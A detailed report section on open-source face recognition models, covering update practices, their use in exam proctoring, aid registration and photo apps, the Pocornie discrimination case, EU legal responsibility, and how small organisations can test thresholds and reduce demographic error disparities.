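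Grother also charted the false non-match rate of successive algorithms from one vendor, Rank One Computing (now ROC), between 2017 and 2026. He called the gains broad and durable, and said that using legacy algorithms was a risk. He advised replacing the technology regularly and writing contracts that allow this.

Progress has been uneven across types of photograph. *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (Klare, 2025) used NIST's verification results to compare the ten best algorithms less than three years old with the ten best older ones. Klare works for ROC, but the comparison covers all vendors.

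| Photographs | Reduction in errors over three years |
|---|---|
| Mugshots | Almost none |
| Visa photographs against border photographs | About 1.5-fold |
| Border kiosks | About 1.3-fold |
| Faces turned more than 45 degrees | More than 3-fold |

A bank that compares clear frontal photographs may therefore lose little by keeping a leading algorithm for three years. A system that recognises turned faces would make over three times as many errors with the old algorithm as with a current one. Klare suggested that the mugshot test may be close to its limit, because some of the remaining errors could come from identical twins, poor images or wrong labels. Stricter thresholds might still reveal differences between algorithms. He also pointed out that no ongoing public benchmark compares selfies with identity cards, so it is unclear how much a bank's app would gain from an update.

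Individual vendors report larger gains. Rank One Computing's *Rank One surges ahead in the latest NIST FRVT Ongoing benchmark* (2021) described a 30–40% improvement in accuracy from a single update. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in NIST's search test in August 2026. ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026) reported the company's claim that it had cut visa identification errors by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. These figures come from announcements of good results, and a vendor can improve a lot by catching up with competitors while the best available accuracy hardly changes.

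Old versions of strong products can also remain competitive. Paravision reported a 42% improvement in error rates over an earlier model in NIST's search test, but its fifth- and sixth-generation models still ranked in the top 30 alongside the seventh.

These figures do not show that newer versions perform more equally across demographic groups. Disparities persisted in NIST's September 2026 results. NIST lists each submitted version separately, with its date and disparity measures, so customers can check whether an update narrows the gaps. Users of open models have no comparable public record.

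### Old open weights in new packages

Customers look at NIST's rankings, which gives vendors a reason to keep submitting algorithms. Biometric Update reported that half a dozen returning developers submitted new ones in March 2026. A vendor that improves its matcher can supply the new version to customers whose contracts include updates.

Users of a free download have no such contract. A developer may publish a better open model, but existing users have to hear about it, test it and install it themselves. Tutorials can keep them on an old version. One InsightFace guide has readers install version 0.7.3 of the Python package, which then downloads buffalo_l automatically. The 0.7 series dates from November 2022. Specifying an exact version keeps the tutorial's code working, but new readers start with old software.

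Repackaging can make old weights look new. In 2026, developers added buffalo_l to a collection of models for Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips. Ascend's guide to running it, *Buffalo_l模型-推理指导*, calls the model industrial-grade. LocalAI has also converted the buffalo packs and the 2021 SFace matcher to a newer file format. The conversions let the models run on more devices but do not make them more accurate or less biased.

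After replacing the weights, the owner also has to choose a new threshold using photographs that represent the system's users, then check the error rates for each group. InsightFace warns that a threshold chosen for one version should never carry over to the next, because the same score can correspond to a different false match rate. Changes to the detector or face cropping can shift the error rates too, so InsightFace recommends treating all these parts as one release.

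### Proprietary customers also run old versions

Customers of proprietary vendors can just as easily end up with outdated algorithms. Grother's warning about legacy algorithms concerned commercial software, and his advice on contracts would be unnecessary if every customer received updates. A government agency that bought an algorithm in 2017 and never replaced it may have one that is much worse than a current open model. Grother gave no figures for how common this is, so there is little basis for claiming that proprietary systems in use are generally newer than open ones.

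Customers of a proprietary system can ask the vendor for an update. The vendor also knows who its customers are and can warn them about a fault, while the publisher of a free model usually cannot contact the people who downloaded it. A cloud vendor can update every customer at once, as Knott and colleagues say Amazon probably did. But customers who do not hear of the change may not retest their threshold or their error rates by group.

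Open models give their users more control over when they update. A user can run the old and new weights on the same photographs and keep the old version if the new one is worse for some group. This is useful only to an organisation that has suitable photographs and the staff to run the comparison.

A contract for matcher updates may not cover the rest of the product. In Cook and colleagues' test, a newer matcher would not have helped most of the people kiosk B failed to acquire, because the kiosk's old free detector had not found their faces.

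## Who builds on open models

Companies seldom disclose which face detector or matcher their products use. Dooley and colleagues wrote that many face recognition systems adapt an academic model or call a large company's cloud service, but they did not name any. The users in this table are known because someone took the product apart, tested it in a laboratory, or published its code or settings.

| User | Purpose | Open component | How the dependence is known |
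|---|---|---|---|
| Examplify | Law exams | Matcher from face-api.js | Researchers reverse-engineered the program |
| Proctorio | University exams | OpenCV's Haar cascade detector | A student inspected its files, and the company confirmed the method |
| Simprints | Health and aid registration | EdgeFace matcher | Simprints publishes the code |
| Immich | Private photo collections | InsightFace detectors and matchers | The program's settings list them by name |
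| Kiosk B | Processing travellers | OpenCV's Haar cascade detector | Cook and colleagues tested the kiosk |

Immich, a self-hosted photo manager, uses open face models to group photographs by person, not to verify identity. Small identity-check firms and makers of attendance terminals may well use the same models, but there is little documentation of particular products.

Download figures suggest many more users. OpenCV's Python package gets more than half a million downloads a day, according to Cook and colleagues, and InsightFace advertises more than 20 million total downloads of its package. Neither figure measures deployments. Automated systems often reinstall a package every time a developer changes a program, and many OpenCV users never use its face detector.

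### An open matcher in law exams

In *Watching the watchers*, Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues (2022) surveyed 180 leading US law schools and found that 99 used Examplify, a closed program for taking exams on a laptop. Before an exam, Examplify compares the student's face with a photograph on file. If the school turns the option on, Examplify repeats the comparison at intervals to check that the same person is still there. A student who fails the first check may be unable to start the exam, and one who fails a later check may have the exam flagged for human review.

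The researchers reverse-engineered the program and found that its matcher was face-api.js, with the project's publicly downloadable trained weights. This allowed them to test the matcher without the vendor's help. They tested it on public collections of photographs, not on pictures from real exams.

| Photographs | False match rate | False non-match rate | Black | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
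| MORPH-II (mugshots) | 21% | 0.66% | 0.57% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| LFWA+ (web) | 0.69% | 22% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| VGGFace2 (web) | 0.42% | 14% | 20% | 13% | 14% |

The last three columns give the false non-match rate (FNMR) for each group. On the VGGFace2 photographs, the matcher wrongly rejected Black people about one and a half times as often as white people. On mugshots, it wrongly rejected white people more often, though it rejected very few people overall. The disparity a law student would face depends on whether a laptop's webcam pictures are more like the VGGFace2 photographs or the mugshots, which the study does not establish.

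The overall error rates are a more certain problem. The average FNMR, including a fourth collection taken in a studio, was 11.47%, which Burgess and colleagues considered far too high for deciding who may sit an exam. The matcher also accepted about one stranger in five on mugshots, and even its lowest false match rate (FMR), 0.42%, is 42 times the limit in the US identity guidelines. The researchers did not break down false matches by race, although NIST usually finds the largest disparities there.

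Changes in lighting during an exam could make matters worse. In the studio photographs, the matcher worked fairly well on turned heads, but its errors rose sharply as the lighting became less like that in the reference picture. Burgess and colleagues pointed out that an exam can start in daylight and end after dark.

Switching to another open model of the time would not have been an easy fix. ArcFace rejected 34% of genuine pairs for Black people and 21% for white people on the same VGGFace2 photographs. VGG-Face rejected fewer than 4% in every group, but it accepted 42% of impostors.

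### The detector in Proctorio's exam software

Proctorio sells software that watches students through their webcams during exams. The software checks that a face is present but does not compare it with a photograph, so the dispute over the software concerned its face detector. According to the AI Incident Database, Proctorio flags students to their instructors if it does not detect a face.

Motherboard's *Proctorio Is Using Racist Algorithms to Detect Faces* reported in 2021 on an analysis by Lucy Satheesan, a student at a college that used Proctorio's software. Proctorio's website described its face detection as proprietary, but Satheesan found files in the company's Chrome extension with the same names as OpenCV's face detection models. When she ran both sets of models on the same faces, they gave identical results. A security researcher whom Motherboard consulted reproduced her analysis.

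Satheesan then tested the models on nearly 11,000 faces from FairFace. They missed the face in 57% of images labelled as including Black faces, 41% for Middle Eastern faces, 40% for white faces, 37% for East Asian faces, 35% for Southeast Asian or Indian faces and 33% for Latino faces.

A detector that misses 40% of white faces would be unusable in an exam, so the FairFace photographs must be much harder than a typical webcam picture. Proctorio made the same objection in a blog post, *Setting the Record Straight* (2023). The company said that the collection includes children, cartoons, photographs of photographs and people hiding their faces, and that none of the images came from a webcam. It also said that Satheesan and a co-author had themselves called the original blog post flawed.

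The objection is a good reason not to read 57% as the share of Black students the software failed to detect. It does not explain why the models missed Black faces more often than white ones in the same collection, unless the Black faces were in harder pictures. Difficult photographs can also hide part of a disparity. The models missed Black faces only 1.4 times as often as white ones here, whereas the same type of detector had a far larger gap between light and dark skin in the kiosk study, where people stood in front of a camera.

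Proctorio also disputed that Satheesan had tested the right files. In an earlier post about OpenCV, also called *Setting the Record Straight*, the company confirmed that it had chosen OpenCV about ten years before and still used the library's Haar features. But it said it had added its own models, trained on webcam images split equally by perceived gender, skin tone and age. It accepted that OpenCV's default models might be biased, but claimed that the files researchers had tested were either outdated or decoys it had planted.

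Outsiders have no good way to check whether Proctorio ran students' faces through exactly the models Satheesan tested. When Motherboard asked in 2021 whether Proctorio had fine-tuned OpenCV's models, the company did not answer. It has commissioned outside audits since 2019 and says they found no measurable bias, but it offers the reports only to current and prospective customers. The evidence is strong that the product used an old open-source method, but weaker that it used those exact models.

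### Robin Pocornie's complaint

Robin Pocornie, a Black student, took a master's degree in bioinformatics at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam in 2020–21, when the university held most exams online and used Proctorio. She reported that the software often failed to detect her and displayed messages such as "face not found" or "room too dark". She took exams with a lamp shining in her face. Several times the software shut her out during an exam, and she had to log in again.

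With support from the Racism and Technology Center, a Dutch campaign group, she filed a complaint against the university with the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, a state-funded body that reviews discrimination cases. The institute's decisions resemble court judgments but are only advisory (*Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*, 2025), and it cannot impose fines or award damages (Erasmus Magazine, *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute*, 2022).

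The institute issued its interim finding in December 2022. In *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022), it explained that Pocornie had no effective way to examine the software. The Court of Justice of the European Union allows people in that position to rely on more general evidence. Research showed that face detection tends to work less well on dark skin, and both sides agreed that the software had sometimes caused her trouble. Together these facts were enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which the university then had to disprove.

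The university had not yet done so. It relied partly on an outside study commissioned by Proctorio, but the study was not public and the institute could not consult it. The university's own login data did not provide an adequate comparison of Pocornie with other students. The institute gave the university ten weeks to produce better evidence.

In October 2023 the institute decided that the software had not discriminated against Pocornie. According to Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023), the university had shown that she had no more problems than other students, and that her problems had other causes, such as a poor internet connection or her glasses. Proctorio said in its *Response to RTL Nieuws* that she had entered each of 15 exams within a minute, except for one delay of two minutes, when she told a support agent that her glasses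 were the problem.

NL Times' *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color* (2023) reported that the institute's final finding judged only one student's experience, and that the institute said Proctorio or similar software might still discriminate in another situation. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom criticised this approach in its *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023). The group had reviewed the university's statistical report, written by one of the university's own professors, and argued that it did not prove the software was free of discrimination.

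Login times also don't capture the whole burden. A student who has learned to set up a lamp may get in within a minute, and the log will look the same as everyone else's. Pocornie made a similar point after the decision, saying "I had to take my exams with a light in my face" while her white fellow students did not.

Glasses do not rule out an effect of skin colour either. At kiosk B, which also used a Haar cascade, the modelled failure rate for people without glasses was 0.45% with the lightest skin and 8.03% with the darkest. Glasses multiplied the odds of failure by nearly 7, which would raise those rates to about 3% and 37%. If taking off the glasses solves the problem, a log or chat transcript will record glasses as the cause, even though a lighter-skinned student might have passed with them on. This does not show that the institute was wrong about Pocornie, because the kiosk was a different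 product and Proctorio may have used different models.

The university lost only on its handling of her complaint, which took seven months. The institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination, according to Ad Valvas' *'VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint'*. In *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), VU Amsterdam apologised to her and promised to review its complaint procedures and reconsider remote exams. Proctorio then ended its contract with the university, and in *Our commitment to our principles* it gave the university's handling of the complaint as the reason.

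### Why organisations choose open models

Simprints, a non-profit based in Cambridge, England, has explained its reasons more fully than most. Its Android app lets a health or aid worker enrol people and recognise them later, so that a clinic can find a child's vaccination record or a charity can avoid paying the same person twice. Simprints began with fingerprint scanners and in 2018 started testing face recognition on ordinary phone cameras, which saves the cost of making and distributing scanners, according to Hinson in *Cisco support Simprints to advance ethical, inclusive AI for face recognition biometrics*. Hinson works for Cisco, which funds the project.

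In *Ethical, inclusive, and open digital ID*, Simprints argued that commercial identity products are often too expensive for this work, hard to connect to existing systems and closed, which raises doubts about whether they will last. If a vendor withdrew its product, a health ministry that had built its records around that vendor's embeddings would have to enrol everyone again, or at least reprocess all the photographs. The concern is realistic in Africa, where, according to Sani's *Biometrics and digital identity in Africa* (2025), 49 countries operate biometric systems and foreign vendors dominate the market.

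Health workers also need software that works without a connection. Simprints' *Open-source platform* advertises an app that runs offline on cheap phones. The organisation's face recognition library, *SimFace*, ran smoothly on a Samsung phone with 2 gigabytes of memory. SimFace finds faces with Google's ML Kit, computes embeddings with the open model EdgeFace and compares them by cosine similarity. EdgeFace suits this use because it is small. It came first among models with fewer than 2 million parameters in a 2023 competition, according to Hugging Face's *EdgeFace-XXS*. The weights there carry a non-commercial licence.

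Local processing also protects privacy, because photographs need not leave the device. Proctorio gave this as a reason for bundling its models with its browser extension, since its encryption prevented it from analysing the images in the cloud. But closed models can also run locally. Google's ML Kit is free and runs on the phone, but Google does not publish its source code. Simprints uses it for detection alongside an open matcher. A vendor can also license a closed matcher that runs on the customer's own computers. Users of an open model can also inspect it, retrain it if the licence allows, and keep it if the publisher disappears.

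Convenience probably matters as much as any of these reasons. Burgess and colleagues thought that exam companies were unlikely to train their own models, because their expertise lies elsewhere. Cook and colleagues noted that OpenCV and Dlib are common in university courses and tutorials, so a developer new to image processing may use the detector from the lesson. Proctorio chose OpenCV because it was the lightest option at the time, and was still using the same method a decade later.

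### What these users lack

An organisation that downloads a matcher also needs photographs to test it on, with several pictures of each person and reliable labels for the groups it serves. Few organisations have these. Satheesan used FairFace because it was public and had labels for race, but Proctorio could then dismiss the result because the pictures did not resemble exam conditions. Collecting better photographs is slow and expensive, and asking students or patients to state their race or have their skin tone measured raises privacy problems.

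Simprints has a particularly hard version of this problem because its partners serve people in countries such as Ghana, Uganda and Bangladesh, who are scarce in celebrity datasets. Some of the people they serve are babies, on whom four other open models did very badly. Hinson described Simprints' efforts to train and test on diverse data and to explore synthetic faces, but gave no error rates for any group.

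The scale of the risk is also unclear. Simprints' partners enrolled and verified 1,404,633 people in seven projects in 2025, according to *Every person counts*. This figure cannot be taken as the number of people verified with EdgeFace, because some of Simprints' projects use fingerprints and its app works with several biometric algorithms.

Teams that build on open models are also short of specialist staff to choose the model, set its threshold and check the results for each group. Simprints offers its partners staff who will help a project choose an algorithm (*Our products*), but a school that downloads a face recognition package for its attendance register gets no such help.

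Buying a finished product does not necessarily fill these gaps. When VU Amsterdam had to prove that its exam software treated students equally, the evidence from its supplier, Proctorio, was a confidential study. Proctorio does provide support during exams, opening a live chat with an agent when a student fails the webcam test. An organisation that uses a downloaded model has to staff that help desk itself or leave the person locked out.

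### Who is responsible when a downloaded model discriminates

In Europe, responsibility falls mainly on the organisation that uses the system on people and on any company that sold the finished product to that organisation. The publisher of the open model usually has few obligations.

Equality law applies first to the organisation that uses the software. Pocornie's complaint was against her university, not against Proctorio or the developers of OpenCV. Under EU and Dutch law, a rule or practice that looks neutral can be indirect discrimination if it puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage and the organisation cannot justify it, even if nobody intended that result. The Dutch education minister told parliament that institutions must make sure their software does not discriminate (Van der Laan and Dijkgraaf, *Vragen van het lid Van der Laan (D66)*, 2022).

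How much an organisation has to check in advance is less settled. The institute did not fault VU Amsterdam for not testing Proctorio beforehand, because the university was under pressure from the pandemic and had relied on the supplier's information. That excuse would be harder to make now, and someone who downloads a model may have no assurances from a supplier.

The institute was stricter with Meta in February 2025. Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that it decided Facebook's algorithm had shown advertisements for "typically female professions" mainly to women, and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm. According to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited discrimination*, the decision rested on Dutch equal treatment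 law, which draws on EU law. An organisation that runs a downloaded matcher on its own servers is closer to Meta's position than to VU Amsterdam's, because it can change both the model and the threshold.

Proving a case remains difficult. In Utrecht University's *Discriminated by an algorithm*, the law professor Janneke Gerards said the other side can refuse to reveal an algorithm because its creator owns the rights, or claim that it only uses the algorithm. Open weights weaken the first defence because someone who learns which model rejected her can have an expert test it, as Burgess and colleagues did with Examplify. She would still need the threshold and the images, which only the organisation has.

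Data protection law also places responsibility first on the organisation using the model. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, is answerable for the processing. Embeddings used to confirm who someone is are biometric data, which an organisation may process only under strict conditions, such as with the person's explicit consent. Those conditions do not normally apply to a detector that only checks for a face, though the webcam images are still personal data. A publisher who puts weights online and never receives anyone's photographs is normally not responsible for what users do with the weights.

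Two student councils and a student asked a court to stop the University of Amsterdam from using the exam-monitoring software Proctorio, partly on GDPR grounds (*Amsterdam court case*). The court let the university continue (Erasmus Magazine, *Court sides with University of Amsterdam on use of surveillance software*). The case concerned surveillance and consent, so it did not test whether Proctorio's detector worked equally well for everyone.

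The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for uses it lists as high-risk. It excludes one-to-one biometric verification whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, so a bank's selfie check usually avoids those duties, whether its matcher is open or proprietary. The Act also lists, under education, software intended to detect prohibited behaviour by students during tests, so a product like Proctorio's would count as high-risk even though it never identifies anyone.

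The company that markets a high-risk system under its own name is its provider and has to examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination, document the system's accuracy and arrange for human oversight. A university that assembled its own exam monitor from downloaded parts and put it into service under its own name would take on the same duties. An amendment postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as exam monitoring (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

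The Act normally requires a company that supplies a part for a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical help it needs, but it exempts anyone who publishes a component under a free and open-source licence. The exam company must then document a model whose publisher does not have to provide that information or help. InsightFace's weights probably do not qualify for this exemption, because their licence forbids commercial use.

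Product liability law will add little protection for people who suffer discrimination. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A manufacturer that builds a defective free component into its product is liable for the harm, but a developer who supplied the component outside any commercial activity is not. The directive compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination alone.

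A customer that bought a finished product may be able to recover its losses from the vendor under their contract. The MIT, BSD and Apache-2.0 licences all disclaim any warranty, so an organisation that downloaded a model under one of them will probably have to bear its own losses.

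## What a small organisation can test and correct

A school or clinic that has downloaded a matcher usually can't retrain it, but does control the detector, the camera, the threshold and what happens to people the software rejects. The table lists the organisation's options, starting with those that take the least effort.

| Option | What it mainly reduces | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Replace an old detector | Failures to acquire | A developer and a few hundred photographs |
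| Improve lighting and capture | False non-matches | Control of the camera, or instructions for users |
| Set the threshold on local photographs | False matches | Tens of thousands of impostor pairs per group |
| Normalise scores | Unequal false matches | Labelled photographs and often a group label for each user |
| Offer another way to prove identity | Harm from false non-matches | Trained staff or a second method |
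| Buy a proprietary service | Potentially all errors | Money and a trial on local photographs |

### Detection, alignment and lighting

An organisation can compare an old detector with a new one by running both on the same photographs, including those from failed attempts. On the kiosk images, a free neural detector found every face that OpenCV's Haar cascade had missed. To show that a detector fails for fewer than 1% of dark-skinned people, an organisation would need to test it on about 300 such people and find no failures.

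The alignment step needs checking too. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition*, initially got only 81.68% accuracy from ArcFace on Labeled Faces in the Wild, where good open models score above 99%. Regenerating the embeddings from properly aligned faces raised accuracy to 98.80%. Their statistical correction improved accuracy by 3 percentage points with the faulty embeddings and hardly at all with the good ones. If a downloaded matcher scores far below its published accuracy on a public benchmark, the developer should look for a fault like this before trying to correct bias.

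Better lighting helps people with dark skin most. Cheap improvements include a soft light in front of the person, a plain background that is not too bright, and a camera that adjusts for height.

A small test can show whether a change helps, provided the same people try both set-ups. The comparison depends only on people who fail under one set-up but not the other. If six people fail only under the old lighting and nobody fails only under the new, a split that lopsided would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

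Some capture software gives each picture a quality score and asks for another picture if the score is low. *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026) reports that poor scores did not always predict matching failures in tests by NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency. A strict quality filter can therefore turn away people whom the matcher would have recognised. The organisation should count these rejections as failures to acquire and compare their rates between groups.

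### How many pairs a test needs

If a matcher's true false match rate (FMR) is p, the chance of seeing no false matches in n independent impostor pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The US identity guidelines limit FMR to 1 in 10,000, so showing that a matcher is below this limit for one group takes about 30,000 pairs from that group with no false matches. A matcher has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. If its true rate is 1 in 20,000, it has a 22% chance of producing no false matches in 30,000 pairs. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

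Comparing groups takes far more data. The last two rows of the table are based on an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Question | Independent pairs needed |
|---|---|
| Is this group's FMR below 1 in 10,000? | 30,000 impostor pairs with no false match, or 47,000 with one |
| Is this group's false non-match rate (FNMR) below 1%? | 300 genuine pairs with no rejection |
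| Is one group's FMR 2 in 10,000 and another's 1 in 10,000? | About 230,000 impostor pairs from each group |
| Is this group's FNMR 25% above an overall rate of 1%? | About 14,000 genuine pairs from the group |

Few small organisations could test for a difference in error rates between groups as small as the 25% that NIST's guidelines allow. They can realistically check whether each group's error rates are low enough, and look for very large gaps between groups.

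Comparing the same people repeatedly provides less evidence than the number of pairs suggests. With one photograph each, 246 people form 30,135 different pairs, but each person appears in 245 of them. Suppose 1 person in 200 has a face that the matcher confuses with 2% of strangers, and no other pairs match falsely. The true false match rate (FMR) is then about 1 in 5,000, twice the limit. A sample of 246 people has a 29% chance of including nobody with such a face, in which case the test shows no false matches. With 30,135 independent pairs and the same FMR, the chance of seeing no false matches would be 0.2%.

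The 246 people form 30,135 pairs, but at most 123 pairs if nobody appears twice, and 30,000 such pairs would take 60,000 people. The test therefore gives as much information as somewhere between 123 and 30,135 independent pairs, and adding people helps more than adding photographs of the same people. If the test produces errors, the organisation can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling people rather than pairs, as Fatima and colleagues did. This doesn't work when there are no errors, because every resample also has none.

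### Setting the threshold on local photographs

The organisation first collects two photographs of each volunteer, taken the way real users will be photographed. It then forms impostor pairs from people of the same sex, similar age and similar ethnic background, since random pairs are too easy to tell apart. Someone should look at the highest-scoring impostor pairs, because one person registered under two names would look like a false match.

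An organisation with 30,000 independent impostor pairs per group can set the threshold just above the highest impostor score in any group. This gives 95% confidence for each group that its true false match rate (FMR) is below 1 in 10,000, even though the same data determined the threshold. The organisation then counts how many genuine pairs in each group that threshold would reject.

A clinic with 200 patients can't collect that much data. To leave a margin for error, it could start with a threshold for which the model's publisher or an independent test reports a much lower FMR, such as one in a million. In NIST's test of the Innovatrics algorithm, the FMR for young Ghanaian men was 21 times the nominal rate. Even if a group's FMR were 50 times the nominal one in a million, it would be 1 in 20,000, still within the US limit. The clinic could then use its own photographs mainly to check whether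 the stricter threshold rejects too many patients.

### How score normalisation works

Score normalisation adjusts the matcher's scores before the system applies the threshold. Linghu, de Freitas Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Score Normalization for Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition*, tested nine versions on five open models without retraining them. The simplest version that uses demographic groups works like this:

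1. Collect a cohort, which is a set of photographs of other people labelled by identity and demographic group.
2. Compare different people within each group, and calculate the mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) of the group's impostor scores.
3. Record each user's group at enrolment.
4. At each check, convert the raw score s to s′ = (s − μ) ÷ σ, using the values for the enrolled person's group.
5. Compare s′ with one threshold for everyone.

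In the earlier example, impostor scores averaged 0 in group A and 0.05 in group B, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A raw score of 0.42 becomes 4.2 for group A and 3.7 for group B. With a threshold of 4, the system accepts that score in group A and rejects it in group B. If the scores follow normal distributions, both groups have an FMR of about 1 in 31,600.

This is equivalent to raw thresholds of 0.40 for group A and 0.45 for group B. With the genuine scores assumed in that example, the FNMR is about 1 in 740 for group A and 1 in 160 for group B, so equalising false matches has created a disparity in false non-matches. Linghu and colleagues saw a similar effect on real photographs when they normalised impostor scores.

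Another version, Z-norm, compares the user's enrolled photograph with the cohort and uses the mean and standard deviation of those scores to rescale the raw score. It can use the whole cohort, in which case it needs no group labels, or only people from the user's group. T-norm does the same with the new photograph. Platt scaling uses genuine pairs as well as impostor pairs to fit a curve for each group that converts a raw score into an estimated probability of a match.

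To measure disparity, Linghu and colleagues divided the worst group's FMR by the geometric mean across groups, did the same for FNMR, then multiplied the two ratios and took the square root. A value of 1 means error rates are equal across groups. The table shows results for four ethnic groups in VGGFace2 at an overall FMR of 1 in 1,000.

| Model | No correction | Z-norm, no group labels | Z-norm within group | Group averages | Platt scaling |
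|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, 34 layers | 3.81 | 1.61 | 1.59 | 2.52 | 2.66 |
| ArcFace, 50 layers | 4.01 | 3.80 | 1.36 | 2.65 | 3.76 |
| AdaFace | 1.93 | 1.90 | 1.62 | 1.66 | 1.79 |
| MagFace | 1.84 | 1.82 | 2.16 | 1.86 | 1.70 |
| DALIFace | 2.35 | 3.13 | 1.67 | 2.46 | 1.98 |

Z-norm within groups reduced the disparity for four models and increased it for MagFace. The two older ArcFace models improved most. These corrections all changed the share of accepted genuine pairs by less than one percentage point. Results for sex were more consistent, with group averages reducing the disparity from 1.20–1.65 to 1.04–1.18.

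The methods worked less reliably on Racial Faces in the Wild. T-norm within groups doubled AdaFace's disparity on the difficult pairs, from 3.46 to 7.06. Some methods also reduced accuracy, although Linghu and colleagues concluded that none did. One cut the share of genuine pairs that the 50-layer ArcFace model accepted from 89.7% to 86.8% on randomly chosen pairs. The tests used an FMR ten times looser than the US limit, and a normal curve may fit less well at stricter thresholds. An organisation would therefore have to test a correction on its own model and photographs before using it.

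### Corrections that need no group labels

Brown and Russell's method, Adaptive Calibration, starts from the observation that the same cosine similarity can mean different things for different kinds of face. If a network places many strangers of one kind close together, a score of 0.5 is weaker evidence of a match for them. The simplest version takes the cosine similarity, s, and the midpoint between the two embeddings, m, and calculates

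probability of a match = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·m + v·s + b))

The weights w and v and the constant b come from a logistic regression on genuine and impostor pairs. The midpoint indicates the kind of face, so the method can require a higher similarity for some faces without anyone recording a user's ethnicity.

The table shows the share of genuine pairs accepted on Racial Faces in the Wild at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. Brown and Russell also retested the 2024 method of normalising within groups.

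| Model | No correction | Normalised within groups | Adaptive Calibration, simplest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, 100 layers | 61.7% | 62.6% | 63.7% |
| AdaFace | 70.8% | 73.2% | 70.7% |
| MagFace | 49.6% | 51.7% | 50.4% |

The older method accepted more genuine pairs with two of the three models, but it did not make the matcher better at telling people apart within the worst-served group. With ArcFace, a random genuine pair from that group outscored a random impostor pair 96.3% of the time before and after normalisation. Adaptive Calibration raised this to 97.0%.

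The simplest version is also practical for a small organisation because, on Labeled Faces in the Wild, it worked about as well with 600 training pairs as with 5,400. But the main tests split the data by pair rather than by person, so some people's faces may have appeared in both training and testing. Brown and Russell warned that a correction may not transfer to a new camera or population.

*TEMPER* (2026) describes a different method, which removes information about sex and ethnicity from the embeddings. On IJB-C, the Gini coefficient of the groups' FMRs fell from 0.29 to 0.04 for sex and from 0.30 to 0.12 for ethnicity. However, the FNMR rose for every group, so a clinic that already rejects too many patients would be worse off with this method. Women also still had a higher FNMR than men (7.8% against 4.5%).

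### The cost of group-specific thresholds

Setting separate thresholds for each group or normalising scores within groups requires a demographic label for every user. Some people belong to more than one group, and others will refuse to state theirs. An impostor who can influence the label can pick the group with the loosest threshold.

The practice may also be unlawful. The GDPR gives special protection to data revealing racial or ethnic origin, so an organisation would need explicit consent or another narrow legal basis. Requiring a higher score from someone because of her ethnicity could be direct discrimination, which is much harder to justify under EU law than indirect discrimination. The US identity guidelines rule out separate thresholds by requiring a fixed one. Adaptive Calibration does not use the labels, but its effective threshold still varies with appearance, and it is unclear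 how a court would treat that.

For most small organisations, it would be safer to set one strict threshold for everyone and offer a good alternative to people it rejects. They can still run a separate test with volunteers who consent to give demographic information, without recording it for every user.

### Another way to prove identity

Having an employee compare the same two photographs is a weak alternative. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes that face recognition is often more accurate than people and tends to fail on difficult cases, which a human reviewer may not be able to correct. In the 2021 test by Dooley and colleagues, people were less accurate than even the academic models, and they did worst on darker-skinned women.

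A better alternative for people the face check rejects is to use different evidence, such as a PIN, a fingerprint or an inspection of the original identity card by an employee who can ask questions. This second check has to be about as secure as the face check, or impostors will fail the face check on purpose to reach it. It also has to be reasonably quick, because a group that is rejected twice as often will spend twice as much time in the queue on average. The organisation should therefore record waiting times as well as errors.

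Giving rejected users another way to verify their identity does not reduce the risk of false matches, because an impostor whom the system accepts is never sent to that alternative. Only a stricter threshold, a better matcher or an additional check for everyone reduces that risk.

### Photographs an organisation may use for testing

Many public test sets contain celebrity photographs that researchers collected without consent, or restrict use to academic research. Xiang and colleagues compared 27 datasets used in fairness evaluations and found that their creators had withdrawn seven well-known ones. Copies of some still circulate, so an organisation may be able to download a dataset that it isn't allowed to use.

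Xiang and colleagues, most of them at Sony AI, published the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) in 2025 as an alternative. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 adults, who were paid, consented to the use of their images for evaluating and reducing bias, and reported their own pronouns, ancestry and age. About 45% of the images come from Africa and 41% from Asia and Oceania. Users must not try to identify the people in the images. Participants can withdraw their images at any time, so an organisation should keep its copy up to date.

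The researchers used FHIBE to test the open models ArcFace, CurricularFace and FaceNet. All three were less accurate for people who use she/her pronouns, and the researchers traced this to greater variation in hairstyle. They suggested making models robust to changes in hairstyle instead of collecting more photographs of women. An organisation that can't retrain its model could invite users to replace their enrolled photograph after a major change of hairstyle.

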